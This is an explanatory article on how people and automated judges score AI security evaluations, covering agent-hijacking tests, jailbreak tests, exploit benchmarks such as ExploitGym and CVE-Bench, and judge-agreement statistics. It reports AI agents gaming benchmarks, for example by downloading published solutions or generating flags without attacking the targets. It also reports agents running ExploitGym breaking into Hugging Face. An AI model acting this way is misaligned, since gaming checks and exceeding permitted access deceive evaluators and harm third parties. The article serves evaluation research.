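# Human reviewers in automated security evaluations of AI systems

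## What people and programs each do in an AI security evaluation

A security evaluation of an AI system tests whether someone can attack the system, whether it will help attack others, or whether it can carry out an attack itself. Developers, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations to compare models, check whether a safeguard works and inform decisions about release. The tests come in large batches. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a survey of tests of hacking ability, describes one benchmark (a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring method) that has 1,507 tasks and was used to test eleven models. At that scale, programs and other AI models do most of the scoring. People write and check the tasks, label samples of the results, read records of what the system did and settle doubtful cases.

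### What the tests measure

In tests of resistance, the AI system is the target of the attack. Many of these tests concern agents, AI models that work through many steps on their own using tools such as a command line or a browser. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes agent hijacking as a growing threat. An attacker hides instructions in an email, a website or a code repository, and an agent that reads them while working then sends out the user's private data or runs malicious code. To test for this, evaluators plant such instructions and record whether the agent follows them. The result depends on how much effort they put into the attacks. CAISI found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, withstood known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but new attacks designed specifically for the upgraded version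 succeeded far more often than the known ones.

In tests of willingness, testers give a model a harmful request and record whether it helps or refuses. They often use a jailbreak, which is a rewording or added text meant to get past the model's refusals, so that one test measures willingness and resistance together.

Tests of ability check whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. For example, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI jointly examined Kimi K3, which its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to make freely downloadable within days of its release. A successful break-in usually leaves a trace that a program can look for, such as a stolen file, but a harmful answer is prose, so a person or another model has to read it and decide whether it would help an attacker.

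### One test from start to finish

CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, relies on people to build its tasks. It uses 40 vulnerabilities rated "critical" in the US government's public catalogue of software flaws. For each one, people rebuilt the vulnerable application inside a container, an isolated environment that the agent can attack without harming anything else. Yan reports that this takes 5 to 24 person-hours per vulnerability. At that rate, 40 tasks take 200 to 960 hours of skilled work before any model runs.

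Someone then has to check that the task has a solution. CVE-Bench keeps a working reference exploit beside each application, and CyberGym, the benchmark with 1,507 tasks, confirmed that all its known solutions triggered the expected crash. Without this step, a score of zero could mean a weak agent or a broken task. Benchmark authors also decide what counts as success. Because attacks take many unpredictable forms, CVE-Bench defines eight end results, including logging in as an administrator and copying data out of a secret table, and an agent passes the task by achieving any one of them.

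Prompts that test whether a model is willing to comply with harmful requests need the same inspection. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) read ten prompts that an earlier jailbreak study had categorized as political activities forbidden by OpenAI's policy. They found that complying with one prompt would clearly break the policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. The earlier study had counted compliance with any of the ten as a successful attack.

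People have to keep writing new test tasks as models improve. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are rapidly outpacing tests that consist of staged challenges or old, repaired flaws. Every replacement takes more hours of expert work.

People mostly do not intervene during the run. The software keeps a full transcript of the run, including the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results, while a program watches the target application for any of the eight outcomes. A pass does not show how the agent achieved the outcome. In ExploitGym, another benchmark Yan covers, the agent must retrieve a secret string accessible only by running unauthorised code. ExploitGym also used two AI models to read the transcripts and confirm that the agent had exploited the intended flaw rather than found an unrelated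 shortcut.

Any such reader, human or machine, needs a rubric, the written rules for assigning a score. The fullest official account of how to write and use one is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network is a group of government bodies whose ten members include the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance defines a rubric as a set of explicit criteria for each scoring level, which evaluators develop with domain experts. It advises evaluators to refine the rubric on early outputs where necessary and to document every change.

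Under the same guidance, evaluators should test each automated judge (an AI model or trained classifier that grades another system's output) against human verdicts on a representative sample. Later steps use these verdicts, called human labels, as the reference, so how people reach them matters. Blinding hides the judge's verdict, and where possible the model's identity, from reviewers, who might otherwise lean towards the judge's answer. When two reviewers disagree, adjudication settles the label through discussion or a further reviewer. The guidance doesn't specify a sample size or describe an adjudication procedure.

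After scoring, evaluators read transcripts to find out how results came about, a step called transcript review. The guidance recommends particular attention to failed runs and odd results, since a low score may come from a misread instruction or a quiet refusal. Successful runs need reading too, because of evaluation cheating, which means reaching a passing score in a way the test's designers did not mean to reward. CAISI, the American institute, had evaluated so many models and benchmarks that people could not feasibly read every transcript, so it gave AI models a rubric and had them search for cheating, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Evaluators can use rubric scores like these to decide which cases a person reads.

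Finally, someone has to interpret the result. CVE-Bench tested the now outdated GPT-4o and sorted its failures by cause. When the agent was given no description of the flaw, insufficient exploration caused 67.5 to 80 percent of its failures. An agent that fails because it stops looking too soon may do much better with improved software around the same model, so its low score is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

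Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves this last step, the interpretation of results, outside its scope. It also excludes adversarial tests of safeguards, tests of agents, and tests of how a model tends to behave, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents and refers readers to other documents. Its detailed advice therefore covers question-and-answer tests of capability, which most security evaluations are not. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces draft American guidance that does cover agents and has a part on analysing and reporting results.

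### Three ways of scoring

A program check applies a fixed test, such as whether the agent submitted the correct secret string. CyberGym's check runs the agent's input on the software before and after the official fix, and passes the input only if it crashes the unfixed version but not the fixed one. These checks take little time and normally give the same result each time they are run. Most of the human work they require goes into building the task.

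Automated checks are also coarse. An agent that finds and triggers a flaw but cannot turn it into a break-in scores the same zero as one that finds nothing, unless the evaluation gives partial credit. An agent can also reach the correct end state in the wrong way. On Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 reached the solution using material from the internet, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded a published write-up of the challenge and submitted the secret string it contained.

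Matching text against a list of phrases takes even less computing, but it is cruder. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of a defence for AI models that take spoken input, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase on its list. The list includes "I cannot", but also "avoid", "regret" and "Hello!", so a friendly and complete answer about how to avoid a parking fine would count as a refusal.

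An automated judge can take the whole answer into account. Lin and colleagues score their attack results with a small language model trained on human verdicts by the makers of another benchmark. Automated judges can handle far more open-ended answers than any panel of experts could, but some give different verdicts on the same text, and their errors can be systematic, in which case more data will not average them out.

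Expert grading is slow and expensive, which limits evaluation at scale, according to the American research organisation RAND. RAND also finds that existing AI judges are biased, fragile and poorly aligned with expert judgment, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. Experts can notice things the rubric leaves out, but they also disagree with one another, so reference labels from a single person contain errors too.

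| Scorer | Cost | Speed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program check | High to build, low per result | Usually immediate | Passes a shortcut; gives no credit for partial progress |
| Automated judge | Rubric and human labels first, then low per result | Fast | Mistakes topic or wording for substance |
| Person | High per result | Slow | Inconsistency between reviewers; gaps in expertise |

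The choice of scorer affects what evaluators measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate pushes evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score, until a convenient proxy replaces what they wanted to measure. For example, it is easy to check whether an agent has found a secret string, but much harder to check whether its unfinished attack would have given a competent criminal a useful start, which may matter more.

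### Attack success rate

The main figure reported is usually the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that the scorer counts as having worked. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates often count harmful requests instead, treating a request as a success if any one of many attempts at it works. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 tries. One study compared an 89 percent success rate for its own method, with 392 tries per request, to a 31 percent rate for a rival method with one try, and concluded that its own was more effective. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues gave the model Llama 2 7B Chat plain harmful prompts, without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83 percent of the prompts, at least one reply counted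 as a success.

Errors by the scorer distort the rate further. A false positive is an attempt that the judge scores as successful and the human label calls a failure; a false negative is a real success that the judge misses. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the rate that an evaluator should expect to report is

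reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look safer than the other. In a hypothetical example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks succeed against each system, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. But it makes more false positives than false negatives on the first system and the reverse on the second, so it reports attack success rates of 60 and 46 percent. With enough human labels, statisticians can correct a rate for such errors.

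### Cohen's kappa and the SARSteer table

Evaluators commonly describe a judge's quality by how often it agrees with people. Lin and colleagues' check is a useful example because they report the counts behind that figure. They drew 500 responses from five audio models, with and without their defence, stratifying the sample so that it covered each of these groups. Annotators labelled each response safe or unsafe without knowing which model had produced it, whether the defence was on, or what the judge had decided.

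| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: safe** | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| **People: unsafe** | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| **Total** | 274 | 226 | 500 |

Judge and people agree on 271 + 183 = 454 responses, so the observed agreement pₒ is 0.908. Part of that would arise even if each side handed out its labels at random in the same overall proportions. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this chance agreement, pₑ:

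κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

People call 314 of the 500 responses safe and the judge calls 274 safe; the figures for unsafe are 186 and 226. Chance agreement is therefore

pₑ = (314/500 × 274/500) + (186/500 × 226/500) = 0.344 + 0.168 = 0.512,

and κ = (0.908 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.81. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, so 0.81 is a strong result.

The judge flags 226 responses as unsafe (45.2 percent of the sample), while people flag 186 (37.2 percent). They disagree on 46 responses, 43 of which only the judge flags. According to Lin and colleagues, in all 43 the model refuses and then explains why the request is dangerous or suggests a lawful alternative, but the judge flags the response because of its topic.

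They conclude that their published attack success rates are upper bounds and that the defence works, if anything, better than reported. The arithmetic partly supports this. If the judge's error rates were the same with and without the defence, the measured difference would be the real one multiplied by TPR − FPR, here 0.984 − 0.137 = 0.85, so a true fall of ten points would appear as 8.5. But the table pools the two conditions, so it doesn't show whether the error rates were the same, and a defence that produces more refusals could easily change how often this error occurs.

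The error rates also do not apply to the rest of the paper. If the judge wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of safe responses everywhere, it would be expected to report rates of at least 13.7 percent, but the paper reports 0.58 percent for a defended model on one set of prompts. The paper also omits the number of annotators and how often they agreed, so the reliability of the 186 is unknown.

Raw agreement misleads most when successful attacks are rare. If 20 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, a judge that labels every attempt a failure agrees with people 98 percent of the time, but it finds no attacks and its kappa is 0. A second judge that catches 15 of the 20 and raises 25 false alarms has a kappa of 0.49. It agrees with people only 97 percent of the time, so raw agreement would rank it below the judge that finds no attacks.

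Kappa also works poorly for rare events. If the SARSteer judge scored these 1,000 attempts with the error rates in the table, its kappa would drop from 0.81 to about 0.20, even though the judge hadn't changed. It would report a success rate of about 15 percent when the true rate was 2 percent.

Statisticians know from medical research that kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all cases fall into one category. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators recorded whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all had randomised individuals, and the evaluators' kappa was 0.04 even though their agreement was 84 percent.

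In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a judge by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of violations it catches and the share of harmless responses it correctly clears. Neither share depends on how common violations are. The paper compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. The first caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms; the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge has higher ordinary accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but the first, which caught more violations, has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

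Collot and colleagues want to rank models, and they are right for that purpose, because the judge that caught more violations preserves 61 percent of a true difference between two models, while the other preserves 49 percent. An evaluator who needs the violation rate itself would choose the other judge, because the true rate is 8.3 percent and the judge that caught more would report 19.6 percent, while the other would report 11.6 percent. A reader can make either calculation from all four counts, which the SARSteer table gives, but not from an agreement figure or a kappa alone.

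## Expert work on tasks and scoring rules before a test is run

Agreement figures such as kappa describe a judge once results exist. Before a test is run, experts choose the tasks, decide what counts as solving one, and decide which requests a model ought to refuse. Nearly all the evidence about this work comes from the people who did it, usually in the paper that launches the benchmark, and they have an interest in making their work look thorough. Some of these accounts also share an author. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, is an author of CyberGym and of three more benchmarks discussed below (ExploitGym, BountyBench and AgentXploit-Bench). The accounts are useful as case reports, but they can't show how carefully the field as a whole prepares its tests.

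### How experts built ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In each of 898 tasks, the agent receives the source code of a real program, a description of one flaw in it, and an input that triggers the flaw. The agent must develop that input into an exploit that runs commands the attacker has no right to run (unauthorised code execution). Academic groups in the United States and Germany designed the benchmark. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, arranged access to models and helped run some experiments. The project had run for about three months when the paper appeared in May 2026, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026).

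Most of the raw material came from public records of bugs. The 520 tasks on ordinary programs, such as the video software FFmpeg, draw mainly on CyberGym. CyberGym's copies contain sanitizers, which are added checks that stop a program at the first forbidden memory access. Sanitizers help to confirm a crash but block any further attack, so the team rebuilt every program without them. It also excluded programs that run a user's scripts by design, because an agent could execute commands there without exploiting anything. When a flaw came without an input that triggered it, Claude Opus 4.6 generated candidates, and people inspected each one and kept only those that reached the flaw.

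For V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, the team collected 403 candidate flaws and kept 185. For each flaw, it built the vulnerable version of V8 and confirmed that the input triggered the bug. It also removed convenience functions from V8's test program that would have let an agent read the secret file directly.

The remaining 193 tasks concern the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Some came from kernelCTF, a Google programme whose participants submit working exploits with detailed explanations. People and AI agents cut each exploit down to the part that triggers the flaw. The builders therefore knew that someone had exploited these flaws, whereas for many other tasks they had confirmed only that the input triggered the flaw.

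### Why a captured flag is not enough

A program checks the flag, a secret string that the agent submits, and an automated judge then decides whether the agent used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues added the second check because real programs often have several flaws, some easier to exploit than the one in the task, and a model may remember attacks on old versions. They wanted to compare models on the same flaw and to help defenders assess how dangerous a particular flaw is.

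The second requirement changes the results considerably:

| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the intended flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16 tasks on flags and by 37 on intended exploits. A criminal can use any flaw that works, so the flag count is the better guide to how often these models can break in. Wang and colleagues rank models by intended exploits, but they also treat unintended break-ins as an important sign of ability.

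To check the judges, two authors independently labelled 59 runs that had captured the flag, then adjudicated their disagreements. They dropped one run that both found unclear. On the other 58, a judge built on GPT-5.5 matched the human label every time, and one built on Claude Opus 4.6 matched it 56 times. In both of its errors, the Opus judge credited an exploit of an unrelated flaw.

In the main evaluation, both judges scored 313 flag captures, and people decided the 19 on which the judges disagreed. The 262 captures by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 went only to the Claude-based judge, so no disagreement could send a doubtful case to a person. If that judge wrongly credited 2 in every 28 unrelated exploits, as it did in the audit, Mythos Preview's true count would be about 152 instead of 157. That wouldn't change the ranking, though 28 cases are too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

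The audit also seems to have used a looser standard than the task. According to Wang and colleagues, the two authors judged whether an exploit reached and triggered the intended flaw. An extract of the task prompt, which the builders sent to the writer of the blog post *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, also required the agent to gain something useful from the flaw, such as leaked information or the ability to change memory. Triggering the flaw and then breaking in by an unrelated route did not count. Such an exploit would pass the audit as described but break the prompt's rule, so near-perfect agreement doesn't establish that anyone enforced the stricter rule.

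### Tasks that nobody can solve

According to the same post, ExploitGym's builders estimated by email that 60 to 70 percent of its tasks are solvable when the usual security defences are off. That would leave 30 to 40 percent, or roughly 260 to 350 of the 869 tasks in the version the post describes, in which the agent cannot exploit the target as intended. Switching the defences on would probably make many more tasks unsolvable.

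Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, call such tasks effectively broken, but they do not accuse the builders of carelessness, because it can be hard to determine whether a flaw allows exploitation. (Their subject is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents running ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.)

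A flaw that lets an attacker crash a program may not let them do anything more. To find out whether it does, an expert has to work out which parts of memory the attacker can read or change, how the program arranges its memory while running, and whether the attacker can combine several limited kinds of access to take control. A working exploit proves that a task is possible, but one expert's failure to find an exploit in a week doesn't prove that the task is impossible. Ruling out every way is usually far harder than finding one.

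One of the V8 tasks shows how a reasonable early judgement could be wrong. The supplied input was five lines long and crashed only a debug build, a version with extra internal checks for developers. On the release build it produced a harmless error message, so a reviewer might well have discarded the task. GPT-5.4 changed the type of object passed to the faulty function. This let it read memory beyond the proper limit, and it then achieved full code execution. The main defences were off, and GPT-5.4 could not repeat the result once Wang and colleagues switched them on.

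On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that the target was not exploitable. Some of those conclusions may have been correct, but the benchmark scores them all as failures because there is no answer key to check them against.

When someone finds a flaw in a software library, security analysts must decide whether it endangers the programs that use the library. Even this narrower question typically takes analysts substantial time, case by case, according to *VEX-Bench* (Zhang, 2026). Security experts labelled 75 such cases for that benchmark, less than a tenth of the number in ExploitGym, and labelling a case doesn't require building a full exploit, as ExploitGym does.

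Impossible tasks lower every model's score. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17 percent of all 898 tasks, but 25 to 29 percent of the solvable ones if the builders' estimate is right. Comparisons between models are still mostly valid because all of them faced the same tasks, but the impossible tasks make the room for improvement look larger than it is. The estimate is also uncertain. Across all their runs, including some with a six-hour limit, Wang and colleagues found intended exploits for 239 tasks, or 27 percent. KernelCTF supplies human exploits for some of the others, but much of the gap between 27 percent and the estimate's low end of 60 percent rests on the builders' judgement.

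### Paying for a known solution

Builders can avoid most of this uncertainty by solving each task themselves. For *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) wrote and verified code to set up each system, exploit the flaw and repair it. The 40 flaws had already earned the people who reported them rewards of $10 to $30,485, so outsiders had confirmed that the flaws were real. But this work limits the number of tasks, and ExploitGym has more than twenty times as many. Wang and colleagues also point out that tasks without solutions have an advantage, because a model is less likely to have memorised a solution that nobody has published.

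Test designers can also keep material secret by having experts write it from scratch. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) describes SRE-Bench, which tests whether agents can work out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours, or over 260 hours per program, writing 19 private programs whose source no model could have seen during training. The team then compiled the programs in different ways and added obstacles to analysis, producing 262 versions and 1,572 tasks, which works out to about three hours of expert time per task. Because the tasks all come from 19 programs, they provide less independent evidence than 1,572 unrelated tasks would.

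Cybench took its tasks from four hacking competitions and records how long the first human team took to solve each one. Yan gives the range as 2 minutes to 25 hours. These times show that every task has a solution, and they measure difficulty without needing a panel of experts to estimate it. In the original tests, agents using now outdated models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o solved nothing that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

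The first solve time comes from the fastest team in a particular contest, so it depends on who entered and is a poor guide to how long a typical professional would need. A long time may mean that the task was hard or that strong teams left it until late. Contest organisers also plant their flaws deliberately, and most of the real flaws in ExploitGym have no comparable record of people racing to exploit them.

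Experts can also make an unsolved task informative by defining the steps towards a solution. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides attacks on 41 V8 bugs into 16 steps, from running the faulty code to taking full control, and a program checks each step. To test whether an agent's exploit can read memory, the program hides a random number at some location and checks whether the exploit can read it back. It repeats the test with memory arranged differently, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address fails. Publicly available models usually triggered the bugs but rarely got much further, while Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 18 of the 41.

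Lee and Brumley criticise ExploitGym for reporting only a pass or fail and for relying on an AI judge. Wang and colleagues accept that their score ignores partial progress. The complaint about the judge is only partly fair, because a program also checks the flag. ExploitBench's approach would be laborious to extend to ExploitGym's ordinary programs, because those programs come from 161 projects and several of ExploitBench's checks are written into V8 itself.

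### What a reference solution misses

CVE-Bench's builders had to repair the benchmark even though they had a working exploit for every task. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) reports that a pilot agent based on GPT-4o kept succeeding at a task that should have been difficult for it. The agent was supposed to make a web application send a request to a forbidden server. The team examined the runs and found that the agent had contacted the server directly over the test network. The old check recorded that the server had been reached, but not who had reached it. The repaired server accepts traffic only from the application. The repair affected three tasks, and agents' success rates fell by up to 10 percent.

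A larger problem was in the scoring of time-based SQL injection, an attack in which the intruder inserts a command that makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delays. The old check looked for a pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by placing the command in a part of the query that the database never executed. Agents now have to extract data from a specified column. The change affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5 percent. If only the repaired tasks changed, neither fall can be in percentage points across all 40 tasks, because three tasks are 7.5 percent of the benchmark and nine are 22.5 percent. Zhu and colleagues are probably reporting relative falls or rates for a subset of tasks.

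They also made smaller repairs. Two tasks had counted a failed login as a success, and one had let attackers open the administrator's page without a password. The benchmark now generates its secret strings at run time, in case fixed ones end up in a model's training data. Zhu and colleagues credit a checklist for agent benchmarks that they also promote, so they have a reason to emphasise how much it found, but the faults are specific enough to be convincing.

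In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) collected published flaws in software for building and running AI agents. A language model helped to narrow the list, and people then checked every remaining flaw against the vulnerable code and the running software. They kept a flaw only if it allowed concrete harm, the vulnerable version would run without proprietary infrastructure, and a program could verify the outcome. The resulting benchmark, AgentXploit-Bench, has 72 flaws from 12 projects.

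People checked only the items the model kept, so this procedure can catch bad items that the model let through but not good ones that it threw out. Checking the flaw also doesn't reveal every shortcut in the surrounding test environment, which is where CVE-Bench went wrong. The selection matters because the same paper introduces an attack system that succeeds on 59.3 percent of the benchmark, against 38.4 percent for OpenAI's Codex. One project, GPT_Academic, supplies 22 of the 72 flaws, so Liang and colleagues also report results without it. In the run they used for that comparison, their system still leads, succeeding on 24 of the remaining 50 flaws against 14 for Codex.

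### Rules for judging harmful requests

For tests of willingness, the main preparation is writing the rubric. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how Scale AI does this. Scale sells human evaluation of this kind to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so the post is partly an advertisement for expert reviewers.

Scoring rules are hard to write in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers ask for the same things. A port scanner, for example, finds the open connections on a network, which a company can then close or an attacker can use. Oathout and colleagues want reviewers to agree before testing on what counts as a violation, since otherwise two people can read the same conversation and disagree about whether it contains one. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the jailbreak prompts from a study that had skipped this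 step and found most of them borderline.

Scale's graders give each conversation two scores. They rate how harmful the request is before they see the response, because a prompt looks more malicious after a dangerous answer and more innocent after a harmless one. They then rate how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. For example, a user who receives working code only has to find a target, while one who receives an explanation also has to write the code.

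The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. Scale records a working scanner as a medium finding if the user asked for a tool to check their own code, and as a critical finding if the user named a target. Graders ignore cover stories, such as a claim to be a professional tester, and score what the user asks for. They also assess the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as handing over the tool. A model can also fail by refusing too much. Scale writes four increasingly risky versions of the same topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

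The post's main figures don't test most of this scheme. In September 2026 Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models. An automated judge counted a violation when the response was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The model with the highest violation rate, whose weights anyone can download, produced violations on 44 percent of prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16 percent, and the best two stayed below 1 percent. The prompts were single-turn, so the results can't show whether graders catch a tool assembled over several messages. The reported rates are based on a single yes-or-no verdict from a model on each response, so they don't measure how consistently people would apply the two scores. Scale could test its reason for scoring the request first by having one group of graders rate the prompts alone and another rate them with the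 responses in view.

For coding agents, which write and run programs, Oathout and colleagues want cyber experts to judge whether what the agent built is dangerous. A rubric can set the standard in advance, but the experts can't apply it until the agent has run. A tool that looks alarming may not work, and one that looks ordinary may give an attacker the one component they lacked.

### What appears only in a run

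Before any agent starts, experts can check whether the input triggers the flaw, whether a known exploit still works in the test environment, and whether complying with a request would break the rules, but they can't list everything an agent will try. In a few ExploitGym runs, agents concluded that the supplied flaw was useless and looked for new ones by reading the source code or running the program on many altered inputs until something broke. More often, agents came across a stronger flaw near the intended one and switched to it.

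A run also shows the effect of limits that the builders had to set beforehand. ExploitGym gave agents two hours per task. Yan reports that Mythos Preview's successes rose from 157 to 204 when it had six hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving within the first 30 minutes. The time limit therefore affects the measured gap between the two models. Some failures had nothing to do with skill. Wang and colleagues recorded 36 refusals by GPT-5.4 and 23 by GLM-5.1, although they had arranged for developers to switch off the usual safeguards.

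Whoever runs a benchmark can also change its scoring rules. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI left out the check for the intended flaw in its July runs of ExploitGym. Agents had worked out how to generate the flags without attacking the targets, and those flags would have passed under the simplified scoring.

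## Experiments that check automated judges against human labels

An automated judge can be wrong even when nobody has changed the scoring rules. To find out how often, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels for the same outputs. Most papers condense the resulting four counts, like those in the SARSteer table, into precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's "success" verdicts that people confirm. Recall, called TPR earlier, is the share of real successes that the judge identifies. Low precision makes attacks look more effective than they are, and low recall makes them look less effective.

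The results depend heavily on which outputs people label. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers labelled 240 responses, chosen to over-represent cases on which automated judges had disagreed. They found 132 clearly safe or clearly harmful. On those, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (78 percent) and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, 102 times (77 percent). Including so many disputed cases probably lowered these figures, and excluding the 108 ambiguous responses probably raised them. Neither figure predicts how the judges would do on an ordinary batch, most of which may be plain refusals.

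### The earlier case for trusting validated judges

Two benchmarks from 2024 provided evidence for using automated judges that had been checked against human labels. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, paid five labellers to rate 1,361 responses and compared nine automated scorers with the median rating. Counting every response without a refusal phrase as a success overstated the human score by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, uses a language model to rate whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is, and it overstated the score by only 0.01. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a classifier to match human labels, and it did nearly as well in the StrongREJECT comparison. StrongREJECT gives full marks only for specific information that answers the request, while HarmBench counts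 any clear attempt as a success, including a script for secretly recording keystrokes that contains errors and wouldn't run. On this evidence, a researcher could reasonably use either judge without collecting new human labels.

### Three audits from 2026

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. Three annotators had labelled each response, and Gao used the majority verdict. One judge was HarmBench's classifier. The other three were small general-purpose language models given a short prompt to judge whether the response complied with the harmful request.

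| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The last column follows from Gao's other figures, which imply that people labelled 270 of the 596 responses (45 percent) harmful. A paper could report a success rate of 53 percent or 3 percent for the same responses, depending on the judge. Gao concludes that the classifier flags too many responses as harmful, while the general models miss too many harmful ones. This is mostly right, but Phi-3.5-mini does both, since its precision is slightly lower than the classifier's.

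The comparison favours the classifier, because Mazeika and colleagues developed it to score well on this validation set. The general models had as few as three billion parameters, had to answer in one word, and used a prompt that Gao hadn't tuned. Their poor recall is a reason to be wary of small models with improvised prompts, but it is weak evidence of how a leading model with a careful rubric would perform.

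In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight scorers from published work on identical outputs. They sent 520 harmful requests to each of two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of characters to the request. The first author labelled all 1,040 responses without seeing any scorer's verdict, following a guideline fixed after a pilot. For serious requests, such as hacking or weapons, a response counted as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For less serious requests, such as fake news, the text had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count. By this standard, 48 responses (4.6 percent) were successes.

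| Scorer | Kappa | Successes missed (of 48) | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, without criteria | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, rating scale, with criteria | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| List of refusal phrases | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| GPT-4o, rating scale, without criteria | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
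| OpenAI Moderation | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |

These scorers gave the two models success rates ranging from 1.9 to 7.7 percent. All eight gave the same verdict on 928 responses, nearly all of them failures. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 real successes, so they agreed mostly on the easy cases. OpenAI Moderation, a content filter that checks the response without the request and has no category for misinformation, had the lowest kappa. The other scorers' kappas ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. Because there were only 48 real successes, changing a few labels could reorder the scorers in the middle of the table.

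The largest of the audits, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), collected 6,642 human labels, 2,370 from the researchers and 4,272 from hired labellers. (Its introduction says 6,442, but the abstract gives 6,642, which matches the sum.) The team took 100 HarmBench requests and attacked four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families in five ways, ranging from simply asking to automated rewording. Labellers saw the original request and the response and rated compliance from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. As in HarmBench, an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. The hired labellers first had to pass a quiz of ten examples. The researchers rechecked 90 assignments and agreed with 95 percent of the harmful-or-harmless verdicts.

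The team then balanced the data so that half the responses for each pairing of model and attack were harmful, which left 2,746. On this subset, guessing would be right half the time. Four trained judges averaged 53 or 57 percent (the paper gives both figures). The team attributes the failure to three differences between the data on which developers validate judges and the data on which researchers use them:

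- **The model attacked.** Models have different writing styles. When the team simply asked for harmful content, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45 percent of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and on 58 percent of those from the larger Gemma model.
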